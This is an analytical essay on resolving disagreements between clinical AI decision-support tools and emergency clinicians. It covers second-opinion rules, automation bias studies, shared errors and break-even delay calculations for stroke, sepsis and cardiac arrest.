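Pozzi and colleagues test the rule on a hypothetical emergency. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of stomach or bowel bleeding arrives with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast pulse. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, but it is small and in one of the smaller arteries.

Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, and the usual treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing. Anticoagulants also cause bleeding, and a small clot may not need treatment, especially in somebody who bleeds easily. The evidence is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

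The hospital in the example has used an AI system called PE-TER for more than five years, and it recommends treatments about as well as clinicians do. No such system seems to exist yet. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with anticoagulants and a fear of bleeding.

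Pozzi and colleagues have two objections to calling a second physician here. The first is that it would delay treatment, which has to be prompt for a pulmonary embolism. Delay would be a serious problem for a patient with a large clot and falling blood pressure, but this patient is stable and Dr. Parker already plans to wait and watch, so a ten-minute phone call would do little harm. The time available varies by condition, and a department can estimate it in advance.

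The second objection is that the new physician may suggest a third treatment. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of thrombolysis, which uses drugs to dissolve clots. Doctors reserve it for exceptional cases, so it would be a surprising choice for a small clot in a patient with a history of bleeding, but a more plausible third suggestion would raise the same difficulty. If the AI and two physicians favor three different treatments, there is no majority. The two physicians could discuss their reasons, but neither could find out why PE-TER recommended the full dose.

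In their own discussion of the case, though, Pozzi and colleagues find a third treatment attractive. PE-TER's output might prompt Dr. Parker to reconsider and prescribe a short course of anticoagulant, which carries less risk of bleeding than the full treatment. Because she would be neither deferring to the AI nor overriding it, they argue that a choice between "follow the AI" and "follow the clinician" leaves out options between the two. Yet they seem to count a third option as a gain when Dr. Parker thinks of it and as a complication when her colleague does. A second physician might be well placed to suggest the short course.

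A compromise also isn't better just because it lies in the middle. The table shows invented figures for how many of 1,000 patients like this one would be harmed, counting a clot and a bleed as equally bad.

| Treatment | Harmed by a clot | Harmed by bleeding | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring only | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Full dose | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Short course, if it works well | 12 | 15 | 27 |
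| Short course, if it works badly | 20 | 25 | 45 |

The short course is better than both original plans if it works well, but worse than either if it works badly, because patients then face most of the bleeding risk without enough protection. Which of these is true depends on evidence about the drug, so compromising can't settle it. Some emergency decisions, such as whether to intubate a patient, also have no middle option.

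Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for every kind of disagreement would be undesirable because disagreements have too many causes. They say it is sometimes better to let a disagreement stand, because it shows that the uncertainty is reasonable and makes people more careful. The journal ran the piece as a target article, but no commentaries on it seem to have appeared yet.

Their conclusion is right about protocols that dictate the treatment, but less persuasive about protocols that settle who chooses the treatment and by when. While Dr. Parker and PE-TER disagree, the patient either gets an anticoagulant or does not. Without a protocol, that depends on who is on duty and how confident they feel. The article leaves the criteria for handling disagreements to future research, and Pozzi and Jongsma leave open which disagreements need resolving.

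### Which disagreements a second physician can settle

Pozzi and colleagues trace disagreements to differences over the evidence, how much weight it deserves, and what matters to the patient. A second physician helps most with the evidence. In the lung-clot case, she could look up how serious the earlier bleeding was and whether the patient was taking a drug that made it worse. She could also ask which patients PE-TER is using for comparison. In the article, the system draws on stable and generally healthy people who did best on a full dose, which is an odd comparison for a 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of bleeding.

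The weight of the evidence is harder for a second physician to judge. A hematologist, a specialist in blood disorders, may have treated many patients with small clots and have a better idea of how often such clots grow. Another emergency physician with the same training as Dr. Parker will probably weigh the evidence much as she does. If both reject PE-TER's recommendation, the department learns little more than it would from one rejection.

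The second physician has no special authority on what matters to the patient. Pozzi and colleagues observe that Dr. Parker's plan and PE-TER's recommendation could both be meant to avoid risk, the first of bleeding and the second of clots. Another doctor could only add her own preference. The patient is awake and has already expressed a view, so asking how they feel about the two risks would be quicker and more relevant than phoning a colleague. The rule of disagreement doesn't mention asking the patient. It also can't do much when an attending considers an alert threshold too low, since the colleague on the phone didn't set the threshold and can't change it for one patient.

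In the invented figures, the AI was right in 100 of the 150 disagreements. If the reviewer's choice always stood, she would have to be right in more than 100 of them to do better than a rule of following the AI. A reviewer who usually sided with her colleague would fall well short, because the colleague was right in only 50.

Suppose instead that the reviewer checks only whether the clinician knows something important that isn't in the record. She backs the clinician if so and the AI if not. She would then be right in 130 of the 150 cases, assuming she always answers that question correctly. That question is much easier than the diagnosis, and she can often answer it over the phone. It takes her only a few seconds, for example, to assess a report that a neighbor saw the patient shaking.

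### Errors that the AI and the clinician share

If the department called a reviewer only for disagreements, even a perfect one would leave 50 of the 1,000 patients with the wrong decision, because the AI and the clinician had made the same mistake about them. Pozzi and colleagues call this "false confirmation", a term they take from Rosenbacke and colleagues. The agreement leaves the error undetected and can also make the clinician more confident in the wrong decision.

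For example, suppose the triage nurse writes "probable urine infection" in the record of the woman from the kitchen floor. The resident reads the note and suspects sepsis from a urine infection, and a language model given the same note ranks that diagnosis first. But the infection is in a blocked bile duct, which needs draining as well as antibiotics, and nobody has examined her abdomen yet. The resident and the model agree because they both relied on the nurse's note, so the rule doesn't require a second physician.

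Shared sources like this one make errors overlap. The table compares the previous section's figures with those expected if the AI and the clinician had the same accuracy but erred independently.

| | Errors independent | Errors overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 765 | 800 |
| Exactly one right (they disagree) | 220 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The AI is right for 900 patients and the clinician for 850 in both columns. With overlapping errors, the number of disagreements falls by about a third, while the number of errors that the rule can't catch more than triples. The department would call the second physician less often because the AI and the clinician were making the same mistakes more often, but a manager who saw only the fall in disagreements might think that the staff and the software were working together better.

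The clinician can also cause the overlap by looking at the AI's answer first and fitting her diagnosis to it. To prevent this, Kempt and Nagel suggest an appeal to professional ethics and a system that responds only after the physician has given a diagnosis. Delaying the response could work for a resident who consults a language model about a difficult case, but it can't work for a sepsis alert meant to interrupt someone who hasn't yet thought of sepsis.

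A clinician who forms her own view before seeing the AI's can still trust the AI too much when it agrees with her. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports interviews in which cardiologists said they would trust or rely on a heart disease tool if it confirmed their judgment. That is reasonable to the extent that the tool makes different errors from theirs. A department can find out whether it does only by checking some of the cases in which the tool and the clinician agreed.

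German breast screening catches these errors another way, by requiring a second expert for certain types of case, whether or not anyone has disagreed. An emergency department couldn't do this for every patient, but it could for a few dangerous treatments. For example, before anyone gave a clot-dissolving drug, a second physician would look at the scan and ask about recent bleeding, even if the AI and the attending both recommended the drug.

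## How clinicians respond when AI contradicts them

Whether the attending has the last word or must call a colleague, a person has to judge the AI's advice, possibly late in a night shift with many patients waiting. Experiments and deployments suggest that clinicians do this less well than the rule "the clinician always decides" assumes.

A clinician can go wrong by accepting wrong advice from an AI, rejecting correct advice, or never seeing the advice. Suppose an AI issues a sepsis alert for a woman found on her kitchen floor with a fast pulse. If a seizure caused the fast pulse, an attending who suspects this but gives antibiotics because of the alert has accepted wrong advice. If the woman does have sepsis, an attending who waits to treat her has rejected correct advice. If the alert appears in a panel that nobody opens, its accuracy makes no difference.

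Accepting wrong advice is the best known of these errors. It is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) credits Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) with explaining it as a problem of how people divide their attention. That would make it likely in an emergency department, where attention is often divided. But a remedy for one error can make another worse. Warning doctors that the software makes mistakes should lead them to reject more of its bad advice, and probably more of its good advice too.

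### Deciding on a transfusion against the clock

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that comes close to a real disagreement in an emergency department. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American health systems watched 12 short videos about injured children. For each child, they decided whether to give a blood transfusion and whether to call for neurosurgery. A voice read out the ambulance report and examination findings for about 90 seconds, and participants then had 30 more seconds to finish answering. The researchers chose cases from a children's hospital's records in which a statistical model put the need for at least one of the treatments near the borderline.

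Each participant saw three cases without AI. In three others, a display collected the vital signs and findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation on each treatment once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. Three of the 12 recommendations each participant received were wrong. Participants knew the system could make mistakes but not how often.

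Technical problems ruled out one participant's answers, leaving 816 decisions to analyze. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The two displays did not differ significantly, and neither changed how long participants took.

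The recommendations may deserve less credit than these figures suggest. Among answers that participants settled on before the voice finished, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55% in the information-only cases and 56% without AI. Up to that point the two displays worked identically, so the recommendations cannot have caused the gap between them. Chance or an uneven mix of cases might have. (The researchers' statistical model allows for the mix of cases, but these raw percentages do not.)

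The counts of participants who changed their minds are more informative. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. The table covers participants who already had an answer when a recommendation contradicted it.

| | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept their own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, participant wrong | 15 | 51 |
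| AI wrong, participant right | 2 | 29 |

These clinicians usually kept their original answer, whether it was right or wrong. They gave up a right answer in only 2 of 31 cases, so there is little sign of automation bias, but they also kept a wrong answer in 51 of 66. Some may have considered the recommendation and rejected it, while others may never have read it. In another 12 decisions, the participant had no answer yet when a wrong recommendation appeared, and 6 of them ended up wrong. People may be easier to mislead before they have settled on an answer, but 12 decisions are too few to tell.

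The participants' comments were just as divided, with 18 saying they had considered the recommendations and 12 saying they had ignored them. One emergency attending valued even a wrong recommendation as a reason to stop and think. A surgical attending found it "discomfiting" to receive one that differed from their own decision, and said they knew how their colleagues had trained but not how the AI had. A surgical resident worried about being afraid, in a real emergency, to go against an AI that had presumably learned from the best standard. Even if a protocol gave that resident the authority to decide, this fear could lead them to follow the AI's recommendation.

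Sixteen of the 35 participants were surgical residents, and all 35 were watching videos, with no team and no child at risk. The experiment is better evidence about how soon clinicians make up their minds than about how often they would be right in a resuscitation room.

### Advice that comes with sources

Dermatologists were easier to persuade. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. After judging whether each citation supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

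The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were wrong when CORA was right adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). These physicians accepted far more advice, both good and bad, than the trauma providers did.

Chanda and colleagues' counts also let readers calculate how different rules about who decides would have done on the same 736 answers.

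| Rule | Correct answers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician answers without AI | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physician decides after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always follow CORA | 644 | 87.5% |
| Always pick whichever of the two is right | 692 | 94.0% |

Letting the physicians decide produced 36 fewer correct answers than always following CORA would have. But exam questions favor the software because the text contains everything relevant, so there is no outside information, such as a neighbor's account of seeing the patient shaking. The last row shows how much good judgment about when to override could have improved on the physicians' results working alone, and they achieved only about half of that improvement.

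*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes several trials of language models on clinical cases. Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks, but they took longer and did not necessarily outperform the model alone. In 2026, Everett and colleagues tested having the AI give its opinion first or second. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither showed a clear advantage over the AI alone. Overall scores can't show whether physicians rejected good advice or never asked for it.

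A low rate of harm can also mislead. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. Only 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But the AI showed a wrong answer in only 120 readings, and the harm rate among those was 10%. The overall rate was low mostly because the AI was rarely wrong, so a hospital that installed a less accurate version could not assume the same rate.

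### Whether explanations and risk scores help

Jongsma and Sand rejected the rule of disagreement and wanted AI systems that are easier to interpret. Such systems would be a good substitute for a second physician if their explanations helped clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

In the dermatology study, citations were only a partial guide to whether CORA was right. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others, so it was reasonable to trust an answer more when a source seemed to back it. The physicians did, which helped them when CORA was right. They adopted its right answers in 93 of 121 cases when they saw support, compared with 17 of 50 when they did not.

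The same habit hurt the physicians when CORA was wrong. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have read a source generously because they already found the wrong answer convincing. Even so, a citation can make physicians less likely to question a wrong answer.

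*AI Consilium* describes a randomized study of written cases in which Jabbour and colleagues deliberately gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The biased advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Mastrianni and colleagues report that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice in some earlier studies and increased it in others, and that medical staff could become more confident in a system even when they thought its explanation was poor.

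*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) concludes that physicians are unlikely to adopt a language model's answer in a high-risk case without a transparent justification. In one of its examples, a model suggested a large fluid infusion for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure. Extra fluid can worsen heart failure, so a doctor has good reason to ask what the suggestion was based on.

It is less clear whether confidence scores help. In the trauma experiment, the risk prediction appeared together with the recommendation, so the prediction's separate effect is unknown. When the researchers surveyed 19 physicians while designing the display, 17 wanted it to recommend interventions and 15 wanted it to show the patient's probability of needing one. Some of the physicians they interviewed found a probability hard to use by itself, because they couldn't tell from "medium risk" whether to transfuse.

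Only three of the 19 wanted to see how well the model performed. That is surprising, because a doctor who disagrees with a recommendation most needs to know how often the model is right about similar patients. A trauma leader has no time to read validation statistics at the bedside, so the department would have to provide them beforehand.

### Triage nurses with an AI recommendation

Experiments with real patients are less common. In the systematic review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, only eight of the 20 studies tested tools in live or prospective emergency department settings.

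The largest deployment considered here was at triage, where Taylor and colleagues evaluated software that estimates a patient's risk. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes how the software shows the nurse a recommendation. iatroX, a clinical information website, gives the main results for 174,648 visits at three sites. After the software was introduced, the share of critical-care patients correctly identified at triage rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, so the share missed fell by about a fifth. The median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. Cheng's *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (2026) also reports that nurses identified these patients more accurately.

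These results are encouraging about nurses and software working together, but they reveal little about disagreements between them. The nurses might have followed every recommendation, or overridden many and usually been right. To tell whether letting nurses override the software was helping, a department would need to know how often they did so and what happened to those patients. iatroX also describes an association, so other changes at the three sites may have contributed. Taylor co-wrote *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of triage software, with three researchers at the company Danaher Diagnostics. A replication by a team without commercial ties would be welcome.

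Mount Sinai in New York compared nurses with software at predicting which emergency patients would be admitted. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes the two-month study, which covered seven hospitals, more than 500 nurses and nearly 50,000 visits. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not make it significantly more accurate. That would be a reason to let the model's forecast stand when managers are planning beds, but not to overrule a nurse who wants a patient seen now, because many patients who are admitted can safely wait and some who need urgent care are later sent home.

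### Advice nobody opens

Good advice from an AI system can't help patients if doctors stop using the system. In *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, Yesil (2026) summarizes a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. The four-week study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, one with access to SHAKED and one working as usual. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. Yet physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

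Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open SHAKED by 28%. If that effect is constant, a physician with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and about 10% after eight. The woman from the kitchen floor would be much less likely to benefit from SHAKED if she arrived near the end of the physician's shift.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but late in a shift a physician may also have more patients or already know what the software tends to suggest. Hours on shift can't easily explain the decline over four weeks, since every week presumably had a similar mix of early and late hours. That decline may have come from the novelty wearing off. The study measured whether physicians opened the software, so it can't show whether tired ones were also more likely to accept wrong advice once they did.

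Physicians still used SHAKED sometimes. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they opened it when they expected it to be worth the effort.

Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED and heads neurology at Rambam, an Israeli hospital, worries instead about doctors relying on AI too much. In ynet's *בני אדם טועים יותר* (roughly "Humans make more mistakes"), an article published in partnership with the hospital, he argues that years of relying on such a system would weaken a doctor's own ability to decide. His answer is to deliberately leave gaps in the system's reasoning for the physician to fill. This might keep doctors thinking, but it would also require more effort from clinicians who already stop opening the software as a shift goes on.

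A department can instead build the advice into the work staff already do. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, another systematic review, distinguishes decision support built into clinical work from tools that only delivered passive alerts. Its examples include a study of 6,848 American pneumonia patients, in which Dean and colleagues reported 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. Building advice into the work makes it harder to miss, although a doctor can still dismiss it.

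### Errors that survive a doctor's signature

Clinicians can also edit AI output and still miss its errors. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on medRxiv, describes a trial that randomized 153 children leaving a pediatric emergency department. Staff prepared their discharge documents from either the usual templates or a language model's draft, and the analysis included 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them.

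Doctors removed 18 of 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record, but they caught only 6 of 22 errors in which it expanded an abbreviation incorrectly. An abbreviation such as "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. Doctors probably notice an invented statement because they don't remember it, and miss a wrong expansion because they expect a medical term there.

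The raters found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records, and families in both groups understood their instructions about equally well. The trial still gives reason for caution about treating edits as proof of careful reading.

Editing can also remove useful material. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports on a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians edited AI drafts of discharge notes. On a five-point scale for completeness, the edited notes scored 4.23, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts and 4.03 for notes the physicians wrote themselves. The differences are small, but the pattern resembles the one in dermatology, where physicians did better with the AI's help than without it but still lost some of its benefit.

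Each of these studies can detect some of the errors and not others.

| Study | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Not looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trauma videos (Mastrianni and colleagues) | Yes | Only mixed with ignoring the advice | Yes, when participants moved on before it appeared |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No, because everyone had to rate the citations |
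| Triage software, overall results (iatroX) | No | No | No |
| SHAKED (Yesil) | No, because reviewers found almost no wrong advice | No, because opening the software is not the same as following it | Yes |
| Discharge drafts (Yesil) | Yes | No | No, because a doctor may have read an unedited draft and approved it |

### If the clinician always decides

In the hypothetical department from the earlier sections, always following the AI gave 900 correct decisions per 1,000 patients, and always following the clinician's first opinion gave 850. If the clinician reads the advice and then decides, the result depends on how well she tells good advice from bad. A clinician who changed her mind as often as the dermatologists would make about 897 correct decisions, and one who changed her mind as rarely as the trauma providers would make about 870.

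These rates come from different tasks, so they can't predict what a particular department would achieve. But they suggest that "the clinician always decides" is a reasonable rule only if the clinician reads the AI's advice, and that even then it may do no better than deferring to the AI. In the earlier example, getting 930 decisions right depended on the clinician overriding the AI only when she knew something important that wasn't in the record. Neither experiment taught clinicians to apply a test like that, but a department could.

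A protocol could also ask clinicians to form their own view before they see the AI's, as Kempt and Nagel suggest. The headline of ynet's *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI* ("First read it alone, then turn to the AI") presents this as a new instruction to doctors in Israel. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which people who had to wait for the AI's recommendation, or answer before seeing it, accepted less of its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

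Under time pressure, people seem to stick with the first answer they have, whether it is the AI's or their own. In one experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, people with less time were less likely to sufficiently correct a wrong AI prediction they had seen at the start. In another, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to accept it when they had less time. In a third, showing the recommendation first under time pressure led to faster answers with similar accuracy. None of the participants were experts in the task, so emergency physicians might behave differently.

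A clinician who has already formed a view should leave it out of her prompt when she consults a language model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the concern that a diagnosis typed in by a clinician can reappear in the model's output as if it were an independent conclusion. A resident who types "probable sepsis from a urine infection, what else could it be?" may get her own opinion back and mistake it for a second opinion.

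When a physician hasn't opened the software, letting the clinician decide means ignoring the AI, even though nobody chose that rule. A protocol should therefore treat unread advice differently from an override. It could require the nurse to read the recommendation aloud when the decision could kill the patient, and let a busy doctor skip it when the decision is minor.

Departments also influence the decision through the paperwork they require. Shelly says that a radiologist who disagrees with an automated reading of a chest X-ray already has to explain why. If a resident has to write a reason for overriding a sepsis alert but not for following it, following it is easier at the end of a long shift, whatever she thinks of the alert. A department could remove that pressure by asking for a one-line reason in both cases.

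## How long a decision can wait

Reading an AI's advice carefully or calling a second physician takes time, and the patient may get worse meanwhile. Mastrianni and colleagues describe this trade-off for diagnostic time-outs, in which a team stops to question its reasoning. Time-outs may prevent errors, but they do so by slowing the team down. A department can estimate in advance how much delay each kind of emergency allows.

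### The break-even wait

The break-even wait is the longest delay for which the expected benefit of a review still exceeds the harm of waiting. It depends on three quantities:

- q, the net probability that the review turns a wrong decision into a right one
- L, the harm avoided by getting the decision right
- c, the harm done by each minute of delay

On average, a t-minute review prevents qL of harm and causes ct, so it is worth doing if t is less than qL/c.

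The probability has to be a net figure because reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clinician's first plan is wrong in 30% of disagreements, and that the reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong plans but replaces 10% of the right ones with wrong ones. She improves the decision in 18% of cases (0.3 × 0.6) and makes it worse in 7% (0.7 × 0.1), so q is 0.11. If a wrong decision adds 10 percentage points to the patient's risk of death, the review lowers the average risk by 1.1 points. A delay that adds 0.05 points a minute cancels that gain after 22 minutes. At 0.5 points a minute, the gain is gone after 2.2 minutes, which is barely enough time to phone a colleague and describe the patient.

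The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| | Average gain from review | Break-even wait at 0.05 points a minute | Break-even wait at 0.5 points a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 1.1 points | 22 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| First plan wrong in 67% of disagreements | 3.7 points | 73 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Spoiling a right plan does twice as much harm | 0.4 points | 8 minutes | 48 seconds |
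| First plan wrong in 10% of disagreements | −0.3 points | None | None |

The 67% comes from the hypothetical department in the earlier sections, where the clinician was wrong in 100 of 150 disagreements. In the last row, even an instant review would do harm, because the reviewer would make more correct plans wrong than wrong plans correct. This happens with this reviewer whenever the first plan is wrong less than about one time in seven.

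The formula assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful, and the third row shows that this can matter a lot. It also assumes that harm grows steadily, but swelling in the throat may do little harm for ten minutes and then close the airway. Using an average harm per minute would then make the wait look safer than it is.

Only delay to treatment counts as waiting. A phone call made while the patient is in the scanner may not delay treatment at all, but if treatment has to wait ten minutes for a busy reviewer to call back, all ten minutes count.

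### A calculation for stroke

Schlemm, Endres and colleagues published a calculation of this kind in *Benefit of Intravenous Thrombolysis in Acute Ischemic Stroke Patients with High Cerebral Microbleed Burden*. They asked how long doctors could reasonably delay clot-dissolving drugs (thrombolysis) to get an MRI scan. Only MRI can count microbleeds, which are tiny traces of earlier bleeding in the brain, and patients with more than ten are more likely to have a brain bleed when given the drugs for a stroke.

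One study combined published results into a model of how stroke patients fare after three months, with and without the drug, to estimate how long treatment could wait for an MRI. The MRI plays the same part as a reviewer, since it might show that the plan to treat is wrong. But only 0.6% to 2.7% of people, depending on age, have so many microbleeds that the drug might be the wrong choice, and everyone else would wait without benefit. The longest justifiable delay was between 0 and 10 minutes, depending on the patient's age and the severity of the stroke. For patients up to 80, even the upper end of the uncertainty range was below 11 minutes. If the drug would still help patients with many microbleeds, the scan could not improve the decision, and no delay would be justified.

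The limit rises in proportion to the chance of finding many microbleeds. If it is 4 minutes for a typical patient, it is 40 for someone ten times as likely to have them. Schlemm and colleagues suggest that some patients over 80, such as those with dementia or a past brain hemorrhage, could justify a considerably longer delay. A department can likewise allow more time to review the kinds of disagreement with an AI in which its audits find the most errors.

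Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) draw on this work in the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*. They say doctors should look for microbleeds first only if the MRI delays the drug by at most ten minutes, and they consider so short a delay implausible in routine practice. Ten minutes is the top of Schlemm and colleagues' range of estimates, so this limit is too long for many patients. That has little practical effect, because the guideline recommends treating without the scan.

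### Cardiac arrest and a closing airway

In cardiac arrest, there is no time to consult anyone outside the room. Suppose survival falls by 5 percentage points for each minute without the right treatment. With the original example's gain of 1.1 points, the break-even wait is 13 seconds. Even if a wrong decision lowered survival by 50 points instead of 10, the break-even wait would be just over a minute. Whoever is leading the resuscitation has to decide, and colleagues can object only if they are already there.

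A decision about intubation may be able to wait longer if the airway is swelling but still open. Clot-dissolving drugs sometimes make the tongue and throat swell. Prabhakaran and colleagues write that the patient may not need a breathing tube if the swelling affects only the lips and the front of the tongue, but that the risk is greater if it involves the voice box, the palate or the floor of the mouth and progresses within 30 minutes. An attending and an AI that disagree about intubation therefore have more time in the milder case, as long as someone stays to watch the swelling.

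### Stroke and heart attack

For stroke, Prabhakaran and colleagues report that each 15 minutes saved in giving thrombolysis is linked to 4% lower odds of dying in the hospital and 4% higher odds of walking independently at discharge. A department can use this to roughly estimate a break-even wait. If half of treated patients walk independently at discharge, a 15-minute delay lowers that share by about 1 percentage point, or 0.065 points a minute. The drug's benefit is about 8 points, according to the guideline. With q at 0.11, as in the original example, the break-even wait is about 13 minutes.

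This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 8 points and the walking figures measure different outcomes, and hospitals that treat faster may also give better care in other ways.

Hospital targets leave a similar amount of time. In *Target: Stroke Phase III*, the American Heart Association asks hospitals to give the drug within 60 minutes of arrival to at least 85% of the patients who receive it. For patients who need a device to remove the clot, the goal is to start using it within 90 minutes in at least half of cases, or 60 minutes for those transferred from another hospital. The association's *Phase III Target: Stroke* time goals break the drug target into steps, with faster versions for ambitious hospitals.

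| Minutes after arrival | 60-minute plan | 45-minute plan | 30-minute plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan starts | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Someone has read the scan | 45 | 35 | 25 |
| Patient gets the drug | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Time between reading and drug | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Any disagreement about the scan has to be resolved in the time shown in the last row, which also has to cover preparing the drug and talking to the family. A ten-minute review that fits at a slower hospital would make a faster one miss its target. Even within the target, patients lose something with each minute that passes. The faster hospital would do better to call the reviewer when the scan starts, which gives her ten minutes to learn about the patient before anyone has read the images.

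Some objections don't need a reviewer because Prabhakaran and colleagues have already weighed them in their guideline. For example, software may advise against thrombolysis only because the patient takes aspirin. Aspirin adds about 0.9 percentage points to the risk of a serious brain bleed, compared with an expected benefit of 8 points from thrombolysis. They also advise against waiting for clotting tests unless there is reason to expect an abnormal result. They recommend measuring blood sugar first, since very low or very high levels can look like a stroke.

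The target is longer for the type of heart attack that needs an artery opened urgently. The *2025 AHA/ACC/ACEP/NAEMSP/SCAI Guideline for Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Rao, 2025) sets a goal of 90 minutes or less from first medical contact to the use of a device that opens the artery. For a patient who comes by ambulance, the time starts when the crew reaches them, so much of it may have passed before the attending sees the ECG.

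### Sepsis

The time limits for sepsis vary with how likely the infection is and whether the patient is in shock, with dangerously low blood pressure or poor circulation. The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), gives these limits for antibiotics:

| Patient's condition | Antibiotics |
| --- | --- |
| Shock, with sepsis at least possible | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition |
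| No shock, sepsis probable or definite | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition |
| No shock, sepsis possible | Investigate quickly, then treat within 3 hours of first suspicion if the concern remains |
| No shock, infection unlikely | Hold off and monitor closely |

SCCM rates the evidence for all four as very low certainty. In CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*, intensive care specialist Kathryn Pendleton says the new guidelines back off a little from an absolute one-hour rule.

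These limits are hard to use in a protocol because the AI and the clinician may disagree about which row applies. Suppose the woman from the kitchen floor has normal blood pressure. The software's estimate might make sepsis "probable", which would mean antibiotics within an hour. The attending thinks a seizure is at least as likely and would allow up to three hours. A department can avoid arguing about the label by basing the review's deadline on the shorter limit. An hour is enough to repeat the lactate, examine her abdomen and phone a colleague. Shock is easier to agree on, and if her blood pressure falls, she should get antibiotics even if the attending still considers sepsis only possible.

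The department also has to decide whether an alert counts as the first suspicion of sepsis. If it doesn't, and nobody opens the alert for two hours, those hours would not count towards the three-hour limit, even though the patient would have been ill the whole time.

### Patients who are stable

When a patient is stable, like the one with the small lung clot, a review can usually take as long as it needs, provided someone notices if the patient becomes unstable. Instructions for "close monitoring" should therefore include times for checks. After thrombolysis, for example, Prabhakaran and colleagues call for blood pressure and neurological checks every 15 minutes for two hours, then every 30 minutes for the next six hours. A patient whose treatment is disputed may need less frequent checks, but the staff should know when the next one is due and which finding would end the wait.

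### What to do in the meantime

An interim action is what staff do for the patient while the disagreement is unresolved. A good one makes waiting less harmful. In the example where each minute of waiting does 0.5 points of harm, an action that halves this harm doubles the break-even wait from 2.2 minutes to 4.4. If the action itself does 0.3 points of harm, the break-even wait falls to 3.2 minutes. If it does 0.6 points of harm, the break-even wait falls to 2.0 minutes, and the department would have been better off without the action.

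A reasonable general rule is to start reversible steps and delay irreversible ones. In a suspected heart attack, the attending can summon the team that opens arteries and repeat the ECG while they assemble. If the artery turns out to be open, as she thought, she can send the team home, which inconveniences the staff but does the patient little harm.

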